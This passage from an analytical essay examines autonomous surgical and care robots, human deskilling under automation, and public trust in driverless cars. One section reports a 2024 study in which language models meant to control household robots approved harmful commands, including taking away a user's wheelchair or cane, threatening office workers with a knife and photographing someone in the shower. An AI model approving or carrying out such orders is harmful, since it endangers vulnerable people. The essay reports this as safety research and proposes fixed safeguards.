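This training helped in the test. According to the project's own page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier once aimed at both tubes together, and the planner corrected it to clip only one. The robot completed the stage on all eight pig gallbladders, none of which it had trained on. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position or added a dye that looked like blood.

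Kim, Chen and colleagues report that nobody intervened, but *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "only routine help from humans", so they probably mean that nobody corrected the robot's surgical movements. They call the result "step-level autonomy", which is accurate because a person still has to do the rest of the operation.

### What eight successes can show

If a robot fails in a share *p* of operations, its chance of eight successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁸, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.31. The experiment is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 31%, which no hospital would accept. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 operations without a failure, and even a 1% rate would mean 7,000 failures a year if robots did this stage for every American patient.

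Long procedures make high reliability harder to reach. Suppose each of the 17 tasks succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole stage would then succeed about 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷), so it would fail in roughly one patient in six. Such a robot would still have about a one-in-four chance of completing all eight of eight operations. This is why recovery from errors matters: a missed grasp does no harm if the robot notices it and tries again.

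Some errors can't be repaired by trying again. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tested a single-camera version of SRT-H, mentions simulated runs in which the scissors missed the duct or the robot cut the wrong tube. In a patient, cutting the main bile duct by mistake can cause lasting liver damage.

### Bleeding, breathing and consent

A robot tested on an organ outside the body doesn't have to keep a patient from bleeding to death or adjust to the movement of breathing. Engineers are still working on these two problems separately. *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (2026) describes a robot that, under supervision, sucks away blood and seals the wound on a spleen kept outside the body with fluid pumped through it. The paper notes that one earlier method of tracking blood assumes that only fluids and instruments move, which is false in a breathing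 patient.

Robots have done parts of operations on live animals. A system called STAR joined sections of intestine using markers and movements that engineers had planned in detail. The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its AI system carried out several surgical tasks in a live animal after training in a simulator.

The closest thing to a whole operation comes from Seoul. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), Yee, Oh and colleagues attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits. They trained a program on the recordings and let it control two robot arms on four other rabbits. It removed the appendix in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds from the first approach to the final cut with an electrically heated instrument. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped an arm before the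 program could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later.

A surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase of the operation it was in, and could take over at any moment. The researchers had built software to recognise the phase from the camera, but its output matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, so although the robot could make a surgeon's movements, it could not reliably identify which ones were needed.

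Yee and colleagues also found that recordings alone can mislead anyone deciding whether to approve such a robot. They compared five versions of the program that differed in how much of its vision network could change during training. The version that best predicted the surgeons' recorded movements put dangerous strain on the point where an instrument enters the body in 69% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for the version that predicted them worst. A regulator would therefore have to see what the robot does when its own movements change the scene, as they would in a patient.

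None of these experiments tests consent. Patients need to know the main risks before they agree to an operation, and eight trials or four are too few to estimate those risks usefully. A patient's consent may also not cover what is found during the operation. A surgeon who finds an unexpected tumour has to judge whether the unconscious patient would want it removed now. A robot could stop and ask a doctor, but that would require having a doctor available.

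### The humanoids that surgeons steered

In July 2026 surgeons and engineers at the University of California, San Diego, described two gallbladder removals on live pigs with human-shaped robots. Their paper, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), reports that a senior surgeon at a console controlled the instruments throughout both operations. A second humanoid held the camera and some tissue for a short part of the first operation, but human assistants did most of that work. On the scale for surgery, these robots were at Level 0. New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery* nevertheless reported that in one of the removals two humanoids "finished the operation solo".

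The robots also did not do the part that SRT-H automated. People clipped the duct and the artery by hand because the team had no clip applier that the humanoid could use. In the second operation, the team dealt with a bile leak and bleeding from the liver bed. The robots sometimes overheated, and the team had to recalibrate or reposition them eight times in the first operation and four in the second. Four people who took part rated the system's clinical readiness at an average of 2.5 out of 5.

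The study shows that cheap, general-purpose hardware can hold surgical instruments usefully. In a standard exercise, moving pegs across a board, 13 trained participants averaged 560 seconds with the humanoid, 878 with hand-held instruments and 118 with a da Vinci. Such hardware could help a distant surgeon operate on patients at a small clinic, but the study is not evidence that a robot could operate without a surgeon.

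### Will surgeons stay in charge?

Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports that clinicians, engineers and officials who met in Indianapolis in December 2025 expected complex surgery on soft tissue to stay "human-led for the foreseeable future". They expect autonomy to come first where the anatomy is rigid and scans show it well, as in joint replacement and some brain surgery, with the robot doing defined tasks while a surgeon supervises. They expect it to take longer where there is bleeding or where tissue changes shape when an instrument touches it.

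This forecast came from discussion groups that had about half an hour for their questions, at an event meant to prepare for a new research centre. AI has advanced faster than many such forecasts predicted. The reasoning behind the forecast is stronger than the forecast, because the rabbit and gallbladder experiments have the weaknesses that reasoning would lead us to expect.

Supervision also suits surgery better than driving. A robot can often hold its instruments still before an irreversible step while a surgeon checks that the clips are on the right tube. A driver watching a Level 2 car seldom gets such a pause. The advantage disappears if an artery tears, and it shrinks if surgeons approve each step out of habit or lose practice because the robot does most of the work. But while failure rates are unknown and a pause does little harm, a hospital that has a surgeon has no good reason to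 let the robot operate unsupervised.

### Patients who have no surgeon

Many patients are not in such a hospital. The Lancet Commission on Global Surgery estimated in 2015 that five billion people lacked access to safe, affordable surgery. Michael Yip, one of the engineers behind the humanoid study, told New Atlas that many communities cannot staff a surgical team, "which means patients are not being treated". From this, a defender of autonomous surgery can argue:

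1. Large numbers of people die or remain disabled because no surgeon can reach them.
2. Training enough surgeons would take decades.
3. A robot that is worse than a good surgeon may still be much better than no operation.
4. So where the alternative is no operation, patients should have access to autonomous robots before those robots match surgeons.

The third step depends on the illness. Suppose 40% of people with some injury die without surgery, 15% would die after an operation by a robot, and 5% after one by a surgeon. The robot's death rate would be three times the surgeon's, but it would still save 25 more people in every hundred than no surgery. But many people live with gallstones for years, so a patient with gallstones may do better to wait, or to travel to a surgeon, than to accept a robot that might cut the wrong duct.

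The argument is therefore most persuasive for emergency operations, which robots are least ready to perform. Wachs lists obstacles to autonomous surgery in remote places and on battlefields: injuries vary enormously, there are few good recordings for a robot to learn from, and there is no agreed way to measure a machine's competence. Robots are likely to master planned, predictable operations first, and patients who need those can more often wait for a surgeon.

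A surgeon also works as part of a team. The operations on pigs in San Diego had a veterinarian to manage the anaesthetic, surgeons to make the openings, assistants at the bedside and engineers to reset the robot. A clinic without a surgeon may well also lack an anaesthetist, a blood supply and nurses for the days afterwards. If a clinic has those people and a good data link, a surgeon elsewhere could steer the robot. The Indianapolis groups suggest that, if the link fails, a robot could project step-by-step instructions onto the patient's body for a medic to carry out.

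The claim still holds for a patient who will probably die without an operation, in a place with a medical team but no surgeon and no reliable link to a remote one. Trials for such patients could be justified earlier than trials in a city hospital. But these patients would be poor or in danger, and it is hard to refuse a robot when the only alternative is death. Researchers should therefore make a serious attempt to find a surgeon before running a trial there, and have a plan for treating any injuries the robot causes.

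### Can a robot care for someone?

Staff shortages are also the main argument for using robots to care for old and disabled people. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a crowded care home in 2036 where humanoids carry meals, make beds and collect laundry. The staff, who used to rush from room to room, now have time to eat and talk with the residents.

Robert Sparrow, the critic of autonomous weapons, and Linda Sparrow rejected this picture long before such robots were close. Their argument in *In the hands of machines?* (2006) runs roughly as follows:

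1. Old people need company, affection and recognition as well as food and clean sheets, and these needs arise in almost every task of care.
2. Only someone who can understand and feel for another person can meet such needs.
3. Robots have no feelings and do not know what it is to be ill or lonely, so they cannot give care in the full sense.
4. Care homes are short of money, so if robots can do some of the work, managers will employ fewer people.
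5. Residents will then have less human contact, which will harm them.

They also think it is unethical to offer a robot as a substitute for company, because any comfort it gives depends on the person imagining concern that the robot doesn't have.

The argument up to its third step would not rule out many robots. A washing machine doesn't care about anyone either, but few people would want carers to scrub sheets by hand. A robot that gave no care could still leave carers more time to give it. So the case against robots that carry trays and laundry depends mainly on what managers do with the time saved.

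An invented home with 40 residents shows how much depends on this. Ten carers each work eight hours a day, and physical tasks take up three-quarters of their time. Robots then take over half of those tasks:

| | No robots, ten carers | Robots, ten carers | Robots, five carers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carers' total hours | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Hours on physical tasks | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Hours left for company | 20 | 50 | 10 |
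| Company per resident | 30 minutes | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |

Seven carers would be enough to give each resident 39 minutes of undivided company, an apparent improvement, but residents could still spend less time with people overall. Sparrow and Sparrow would point out that carers and residents also talk during tasks such as dressing. If the carers did all their tasks beside the residents, a cut from ten carers to seven would reduce the hours residents spent with a human being from 80 to 56. The loss would be smaller if the robots took over work that carers do elsewhere, such as laundry. A funder could also pay for robots only if the home keeps its staff.

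Robots don't always save time. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot. Staff soon stopped using it because wheeling it from room to room took too long and left them less time with residents.

### Dignity and being alone

Some people may prefer a machine's help with washing and using the toilet because a machine feels nothing. Being undressed by a stranger can be humiliating, and a different stranger may come each week. Someone who can use the toilet with a robot's help at three in the morning, without ringing for anyone, has gained privacy and some independence. For that person, the lack of inner life that Sparrow and Sparrow count against the robot is an advantage.

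Other people would feel that a machine was handling them like luggage, and a person with dementia might be terrified. Neither reaction is mistaken, so the person who needs the help should choose, which they can do only if a human carer is also available. This seriously limits care without staff, because a home that has dismissed its night carers can't offer that choice.

If a person lives alone and gets no help, a robot that lifted them out of bed each morning would not take a carer's place. It could still become an excuse for never sending a carer, as Sparrow and Sparrow fear. But withholding the robot for that reason would leave the person in bed and no less isolated.

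Reliability is another difficulty. Rachman and colleagues calculate that if a robot makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, it makes 100 mistakes a day. At 99.99% it would still make one. Most mistakes would be minor, such as spilling tea, but in a few the robot would drop a person. People who can supervise the robot themselves may catch some of these mistakes in time, but someone with advanced dementia cannot, so unsupervised robots would be most dangerous for those least able to notice a problem.

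### Would the robot refuse a harmful order?

Many engineers now want to control household robots with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these can turn an ordinary request into a plan. Researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham tested several such models in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024). They checked whether the models discriminated when given personal details about people, such as nationality or religion, and whether the models would accept harmful commands in everyday language.

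King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* reports that every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. All of them approved a command to take away a user's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Euronews' *AI powered robots are unsafe for personal use scientists warn* (2025) adds that OpenAI's model found it "acceptable" for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife and to photograph someone in the shower without their consent.

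The researchers tested only the models' answers, and no robot carried out the orders. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to how a robot built in late 2026 would behave. "At least one" is also a strict test, because a model that wrongly approved 1% of harmful commands would have a 63% chance of approving at least one out of 100.

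The mistake with mobility aids is more worrying than that calculation suggests, because all the models made it and it is easy to make. Moving a wheelchair away from a bed is ordinary tidying if the owner is asleep and a carer will bring it back, but it traps an owner who lives alone and needs the toilet. A human carer would usually see the difference without being told, but a robot needs information about who is in the house, what they can do and when help will come.

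Engineers can add limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. The rabbit surgery robot could switch on its cutting current only if five conditions held, including that its jaws were closed and that a human operator had not blocked it. A care robot could likewise have a fixed rule against leaving a walking frame out of its owner's reach. Such rules protect people only from dangers someone has foreseen. Lindahl (2025) reports for Carnegie Mellon that the researchers want regular risk assessments to find other dangers before AI systems control real robots.

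## What happens to human skill when robots take over the work?

A robot that does a job well also takes away the practice through which people learn the job and stay good at it. Critics of full automation call this loss deskilling, and they count it against reliable robots as well as unreliable ones. Experienced workers may get rusty, and newcomers may never learn the skill at all. People may also get worse at judging what someone else needs or deserves, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. The argument runs roughly the same way in each case:

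1. The skill is valuable, either for its own sake or because people will need it when the robot fails.
2. People acquire and keep the skill only through practice.
3. A robot that takes over the work removes that practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.
5. So people will lose something valuable, which is a reason not to hand over the work.

The weakest premise is usually that nothing replaces the practice, because people can train in simulators or keep doing some of the work by hand. The premise that the skill is valuable is also false for many skills.

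None of the main studies tested a fully autonomous robot. Autopilots fly aircraft, but pilots watch them. In the research on surgical training, surgeons steer the robots. The best-known medical study, on colonoscopy, concerns software that only marks a video image.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, used a Boeing 747 simulator to test 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. Only two ever practised without both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Most could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand without serious deviations.

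The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles when judging where they had to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach.

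The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors, after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts the crew to such faults. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not show that automation had made them worse. They found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors, and that mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Perhaps pilots who closely follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, but inattentive pilots might have been worse navigators anyway.

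*Flying the Needles* (2016) found a loss of manual flying skill too. When 126 randomly chosen airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand, long-haul pilots kept to the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, and a pilot can get noticeably less precise without exceeding those limits. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month, so automation is not the only reason they lack practice.

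Pilots and their employers may not notice the decline in manual flying skills. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes an older study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, yet flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports a survey of 23 airlines, 30% of which admitted they knew little about how well their pilots fly by hand.

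Manual flying skill still matters because a pilot cannot stop mid-flight and wait for help. *Conversation Aviation* (2026), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), ranks aircraft upset, an unintended state such as too steep a bank, as the highest risk in commercial air transport. EASA lists poor manual flying among the causes, along with confusion about what the automation is doing. But upsets are rare, and the autopilot may well prevent more accidents than out-of-practice pilots cause.

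### Surgeons who never get the controls

Surgical trainees traditionally learn by doing gradually more of the operation while a senior surgeon supervises. In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part. With a surgical robot, one person at the console can control all the instruments, so the trainee may spend the operation watching.

The researcher Matt Beane spent two years studying surgical training at five American hospitals. He observed 94 operations totaling 478 hours, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more teaching hospitals, according to his account in SurgRob's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). His paper, *Shadow Learning* (2018), found that the usual way of learning worked well in open surgery but failed in robotic surgery. He told UC Santa Barbara, his university, that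 trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

A few trainees became skilled anyway, through what Beane calls shadow learning. They practised at length on simulators, watched recorded operations on YouTube, or operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. In The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery*, he explains that this hurt the other trainees, because senior surgeons gave more console time to those who could already operate well. The successful trainees also specialised narrowly in robotic surgery, although most were going into jobs that required general skills.

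Beane's fieldwork shows clearly how newcomers lose practice, but it does not measure harm to patients. The trainees also lost practice to a senior surgeon, not to an autonomous machine, so a hospital could fix much of the problem by changing how it teaches. The University of Colorado, for example, runs an annual simulation course for senior trainees, one of whom says in CU Anschutz's *Residents build robotic surgery skills* that console time is hard to get in ordinary clinical work. A robot that operated without a surgeon would make the shortage of practice worse, because the surgeons who teach the trainees would lose practice too.

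### Doctors and software that spots growths

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the software was active only on certain days, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) could compare how well 19 experienced doctors performed without it in the three months before and after its introduction.

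The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Other explanations are harder to exclude. All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of one another, which left no group of doctors without it for comparison. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies with and without the software in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each inspection took. The largest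 falls came at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which might have dropped towards the average anyway.

Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before they had it. Either their skill fell so far that the software could not make up for it, or something else changed, such as the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences between the two groups of patients probably remained.

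A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used such software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The researchers counted the share of patients in whom a doctor found a growth at least 5 mm across:

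| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Their later figure of 36.3% was not significantly higher than their first, and the difference nearly disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. For the experienced doctors, the statistical range includes a fall of about five percentage points, so we can't rule out a modest loss.

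Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who expects help tomorrow may look less carefully today, then look more carefully again once the help is permanently removed. If so, the Polish result would reflect reduced attention more than lost skill.

A third study is closer to the Polish one, because doctors worked both with and without the software over the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) compared 4,712 patients at a single centre over three years and found no decline in unaided detection. But doctors may have improved with experience over those three years, which could hide some deskilling. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the wider evidence on AI in diagnosis and concludes that the studies of harm do not establish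 how large or lasting it is. The Polish figures are therefore a reason to run better trials, but they are weak support for any claim about robots.

### Moral skill in care and war

Vallor argues in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) that people can lose moral skills in the way that craftsmen lose manual ones. Following Aristotle, she thinks that people learn to act well by practising, and that good intentions are not enough. Someone may sincerely want to comfort a frightened patient and still not know when to speak and when to sit quietly. Her argument can be put like this:

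1. People develop moral skill by repeatedly facing situations that call for it and seeing how their responses turn out.
2. Looking after dependent people and making decisions about force in war are important occasions for this practice.
3. Machines that take over these tasks leave people with fewer such occasions.
4. People without moral skill cannot act well reliably, even if they want to.
5. So these machines may make people morally worse, even if the machines do the tasks well.

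Vallor worries that autonomous weapons would give soldiers fewer chances to develop courage, restraint and good judgement about force. This would be a problem even for an army that relied on such weapons, because someone would still have to decide where to send them and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. An officer who has never faced such a decision in person may make it badly.

In care, the concern applies to families as well as professionals. A son who feeds his mother every evening may learn patience and how to tell fear from stubbornness, and he may use both with other people for the rest of his life. Even if a robot could care for his mother perfectly, he would miss the chance to learn these things by doing it himself.

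Vallor does not reject care robots. In an earlier paper, *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), she accepts that a carer with too little support can become exhausted and withdraw emotionally, and that a robot which shared the burden might help that person go on caring well. So the effect depends on which tasks the robot takes, since a carer learns much more about other people from helping someone dress than from washing sheets.

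Her argument rests on an analogy with other skills, not on measurements of carers or soldiers before and after robots arrived. The analogy is reasonable, but people can also learn the wrong lessons from practice. A rushed carer may learn to ignore a call bell, and the survey of American troops in Iraq that Ronald Arkin cites suggests that soldiers do not reliably learn restraint from combat.

It is also doubtful that anyone should have to give others this practice. A woman who would rather have a robot wash her does not owe her son or her nurse the chance to learn patience by doing it. The objection is stronger in war. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, an army could not justify the extra deaths from using soldiers instead by what those soldiers learned. Vallor could answer that future patients and civilians benefit when carers and soldiers have good judgement. But that is a reason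 to try other kinds of practice, such as training in which officers face difficult decisions about civilians, before keeping robots out of the work.

### Skills people do not miss, and skills they gain

People have given up many skills without regret. Lift attendants once stopped the car level with each floor by hand, and few passengers today wish they could do it. If an automatic lift breaks down, it stops, and the people inside wait for a mechanic. They don't need the attendant's skill, so the first premise of the argument fails.

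Other skills turn out to be useful after people have dropped them. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars, then brought the lessons back in 2015, partly from concern that an enemy could disable satellite positioning. By then, navigating by the stars was useful only as a backup that would still work if satellite positioning failed.

Automation can also help people learn. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more growths with the software on, although the improvement did not clearly last. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with such software did better in later colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors. Workers may also learn skills that did not exist before, such as diagnosing a robot's faults. New skills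 make up for a lost one only if they serve the same purpose, and knowing how to repair a surgical robot does not enable someone to stop a patient's bleeding.

Deliberate practice is the most direct answer to deskilling. EASA's *SIB 2013-05R1*, a safety bulletin revised in June 2025, encourages airlines to include manual flying in training and, when feasible, on ordinary flights, taking into account the crew's workload and the phase of flight. But Halldale reports that many airlines discourage or prohibit manual flying with passengers on board, and that pilots avoid it for fear that the flight recorder will show a deviation. Simulators are safer, but Sunjoo Advani, who presented the survey, considers them too forgiving to build confidence for real weather and surprises.

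The kind of practice matters too. Casner and colleagues suspect that steering by hand while following the flight director's instructions does little to keep a pilot's instrument reading sharp. They suggest more practice in navigation and fault-finding, some of it on ordinary computers. Based on interviews with 13 Canadian specialists, *When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) recommends that new doctors get practice both with and without the software. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

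### Assistance that leaves something to learn

Engineers can also design the machine so that its user keeps learning. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar in rehabilitation robots, which already adjust their help to a patient's performance so that the patient relearns a movement.

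Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, tried this with driving. In ordinary shared control, the car blends the driver's steering with a machine's, perhaps 20% to 80%. The driver may then take a corner smoothly despite steering badly, and learn the wrong lesson. Their method works differently:

1. It estimates how much better the learner would do with help than without it from each position on the road. A small difference means that the position is too easy or too hard to teach much. A large one means that there is something to learn.
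2. It looks a short way ahead at several possible paths and gives each a score: *w*₁ × average learning value + *w*₂ × performance on the task. The researchers gave the two parts equal weight.
3. It guides the car towards the path with the highest score.
4. It gives the driver more control where the learning value is high. If the machine's usual share is 80% and the learning value is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, its share drops to 80% × (1 − 0.5), or 40%.

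Sixty people, mostly university students, practised either racing or parallel parking in a driving simulator. For each task, ten used the new method, ten used ordinary shared control and ten practised alone. Everyone then drove without help. In racing, the group that used the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as the group that used ordinary shared control. They also had about half as many collisions during practice as the people who practised alone, but those who practised alone improved their lap times more.

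In parking, learners improved more than seven times as much with the new method as with ordinary shared control, but mainly when the car started at an angle they had not practised. Ordinary shared control was safer during parking practice.

The experiment measured how quickly beginners learned in about an hour. It did not test whether experienced drivers keep their skill over months of assistance, or whether the beginners remembered anything a week later, so it does not establish the reduction in "skill atrophy" claimed in the paper's subtitle. It is still useful evidence that a machine can both help people and teach them. The method would not help a passenger in a driverless taxi learn or keep driving skills, because the passenger does none of the driving.

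### Which kind of automation depends more on human skill?

Partial automation erodes the human skill it depends on. A Level 2 car needs a driver who can take over in an emergency, but the more the car drives, the less practice the driver gets. Bainbridge noticed this irony in industrial plants in 1983. "The more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets," Casner told Inside Science.

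Full automation avoids this problem as long as the robot can handle its own failures. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop without help, so its passenger's driving skill doesn't matter. This favours full over partial automation wherever a machine can stop safely, but not in surgery, where a robot could stop halfway through an operation in a hospital with no surgeon to take over.

The loss of human skill becomes a problem again when many robots fail together. When Waymo gave up freeway rides in November 2026, its customers could still hire a human driver or drive themselves. Suppose the same thing happened in forty years, in a city where few people under fifty had ever driven. Passengers in the stopped cars might be safe, but the city would have too few people who could drive ambulances, and training more would take weeks or months.

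### When is a human fallback worth its training cost?

A fallback is worth paying for only if practised people would rescue enough situations that unpractised people would not. Let *F* be the number of robot failures a year that threaten a life, *s* the share that a practised person would rescue and *u* the share that an unpractised person would rescue. If practice itself costs *C* lives a year, keeping people in practice saves lives overall only when:

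*F*(*s* − *u*) > *C*

Practice can lead to deaths because people have to do real work less safely than the robot would. In a hypothetical group of hospitals, robots perform 20,000 operations a year and fail dangerously in one of every 10,000, so *F* = 2. A practised surgeon would save 90% of those patients and a rusty one 60%. Keeping surgeons in practice would save 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 lives a year.

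If the surgeons keep in practice by doing 1,000 of the operations themselves each year, and one more patient in every thousand dies than with the robot, the practice would cause one extra death a year, more than it would prevent. If the robots failed five times as often, it would prevent about three deaths for each one it caused. Simulator training could be worthwhile even with the more reliable robots, since it puts no patients at risk, though the hospitals would still have to pay for the surgeons' time.

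This calculation treats failures as isolated events. If a software fault forced the hospitals to withdraw every robot for a month, nearly 1,700 patients would need a surgeon or have to wait. Many could wait safely, but some, such as those with a burst appendix, would need surgery immediately. The hospitals would therefore need some surgeons in full practice, even if individual robots almost never failed. Five surgeons who each did 200 operations a year would probably be more useful in that month than 100 who each did ten, because recent practice matters so much. But five surgeons could not stand by in every operating theatre, so they would be little help to a patient whose robot stopped without warning.

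The person also needs time to use the skill. A surgeon in the next room may have several minutes to take over from a robot that has stopped safely, and a pilot at cruising altitude often has time to work out which instrument is wrong. When a child appears in front of a self-driving taxi, the passenger has less than a second to react, so driving practice would not help. The company would save more lives by spending money on better brakes or sensors than on training the passenger.

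## Do people trust unsupervised robots, and should their distrust count?

Most Americans would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and about half oppose driverless taxis in their own town. Critics of full automation treat this distrust as a reason to hold back fully autonomous robots. Defenders tend to treat it as a misunderstanding that better information, or a ride in a driverless car, would correct. It could be either, depending on why people distrust the robots and whether they can avoid them.

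### What recent surveys found

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" 7% answered extremely or very comfortable, 16% said somewhat, and 71% said not too or not at all. In May, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked 1,112 adult U.S. citizens which is safer to ride in now, and 65% chose a car driven by an average person while 7% chose a driverless car. In the same poll, 51% opposed allowing driverless taxis in their town and 31% supported it. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of Britons are also uneasy about driverless cars.

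These questions do not name a company, and many people are unsure what a driverless car is. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) surveyed 2,898 vehicle owners and found that only 58% correctly identified full automation. Some respondents who expressed distrust may therefore have been thinking of Tesla's supervised software, or of no particular car.

Whether distrust of driverless cars is growing depends on the survey question. *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 58% of respondents in an October 2025 Gallup poll thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human drivers, up from 47% in 2018. In YouGov's polling, the share who would feel unsafe as passengers fell slightly, to 61% from 68% in the earlier poll reported in *Driverless cars face skeptical U.S. public*. JD Power's confidence index stands at 39 out of 100,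 the same as in 2024. None of these results reflects how much evidence about Waymo's safety has accumulated since 2018.

People's trust depends on the job. JD Power found that 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% trusted one to carry children. Surveys on surgery are rarer and older. In a Pew survey of about 11,000 adults in December 2022, 40% said they would want an AI-driven surgical robot used in their own operation and 59% said they would not. Hardly any of them could have had experience with such a robot.

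### Does a ride change people's minds?

People who have ridden in a driverless car trust the technology much more than people who haven't. According to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 40% of past riders would be extremely or very comfortable in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, surveyed 8,567 adults and found that 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of non-riders.

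Part of the gap must exist before anyone gets in, because people who already like the idea are more likely to try it. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% of riders surveyed by Cox Automotive, a car-industry company, said their view had improved. That is better evidence that rides change minds, although people may misremember what they used to think. Cox's sample may also be unusual. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxi, but many still have concerns* reports that 18% of respondents had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's figure for driverless cars.

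However, a pleasant ride is very weak evidence of safety. Even if a car crashed ten times as often as the human drivers in the IIHS study, someone who took a hundred five-mile trips in it would have a 98% chance of never being in a crash serious enough to report. Rides probably relieve passengers of the fear that the car will do something strange at every junction, and it's reasonable for them to lose that fear, but they can't learn from their rides whether the car is safer than a human driver.

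Riding in an autonomous vehicle doesn't remove every objection. Three-quarters of the people Batur and Pendyala surveyed wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong, and as many wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. People who had ridden in one were just as likely to want both as people who hadn't.

### Why one crash can outweigh good statistics

The AAA, an American motoring club, regularly asks drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share who were too afraid rose from 63% to 73% within a few months, during which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. News outlets report crashes but not uneventful miles, so people remember the crash and have no memory of safe driving to weigh against it.

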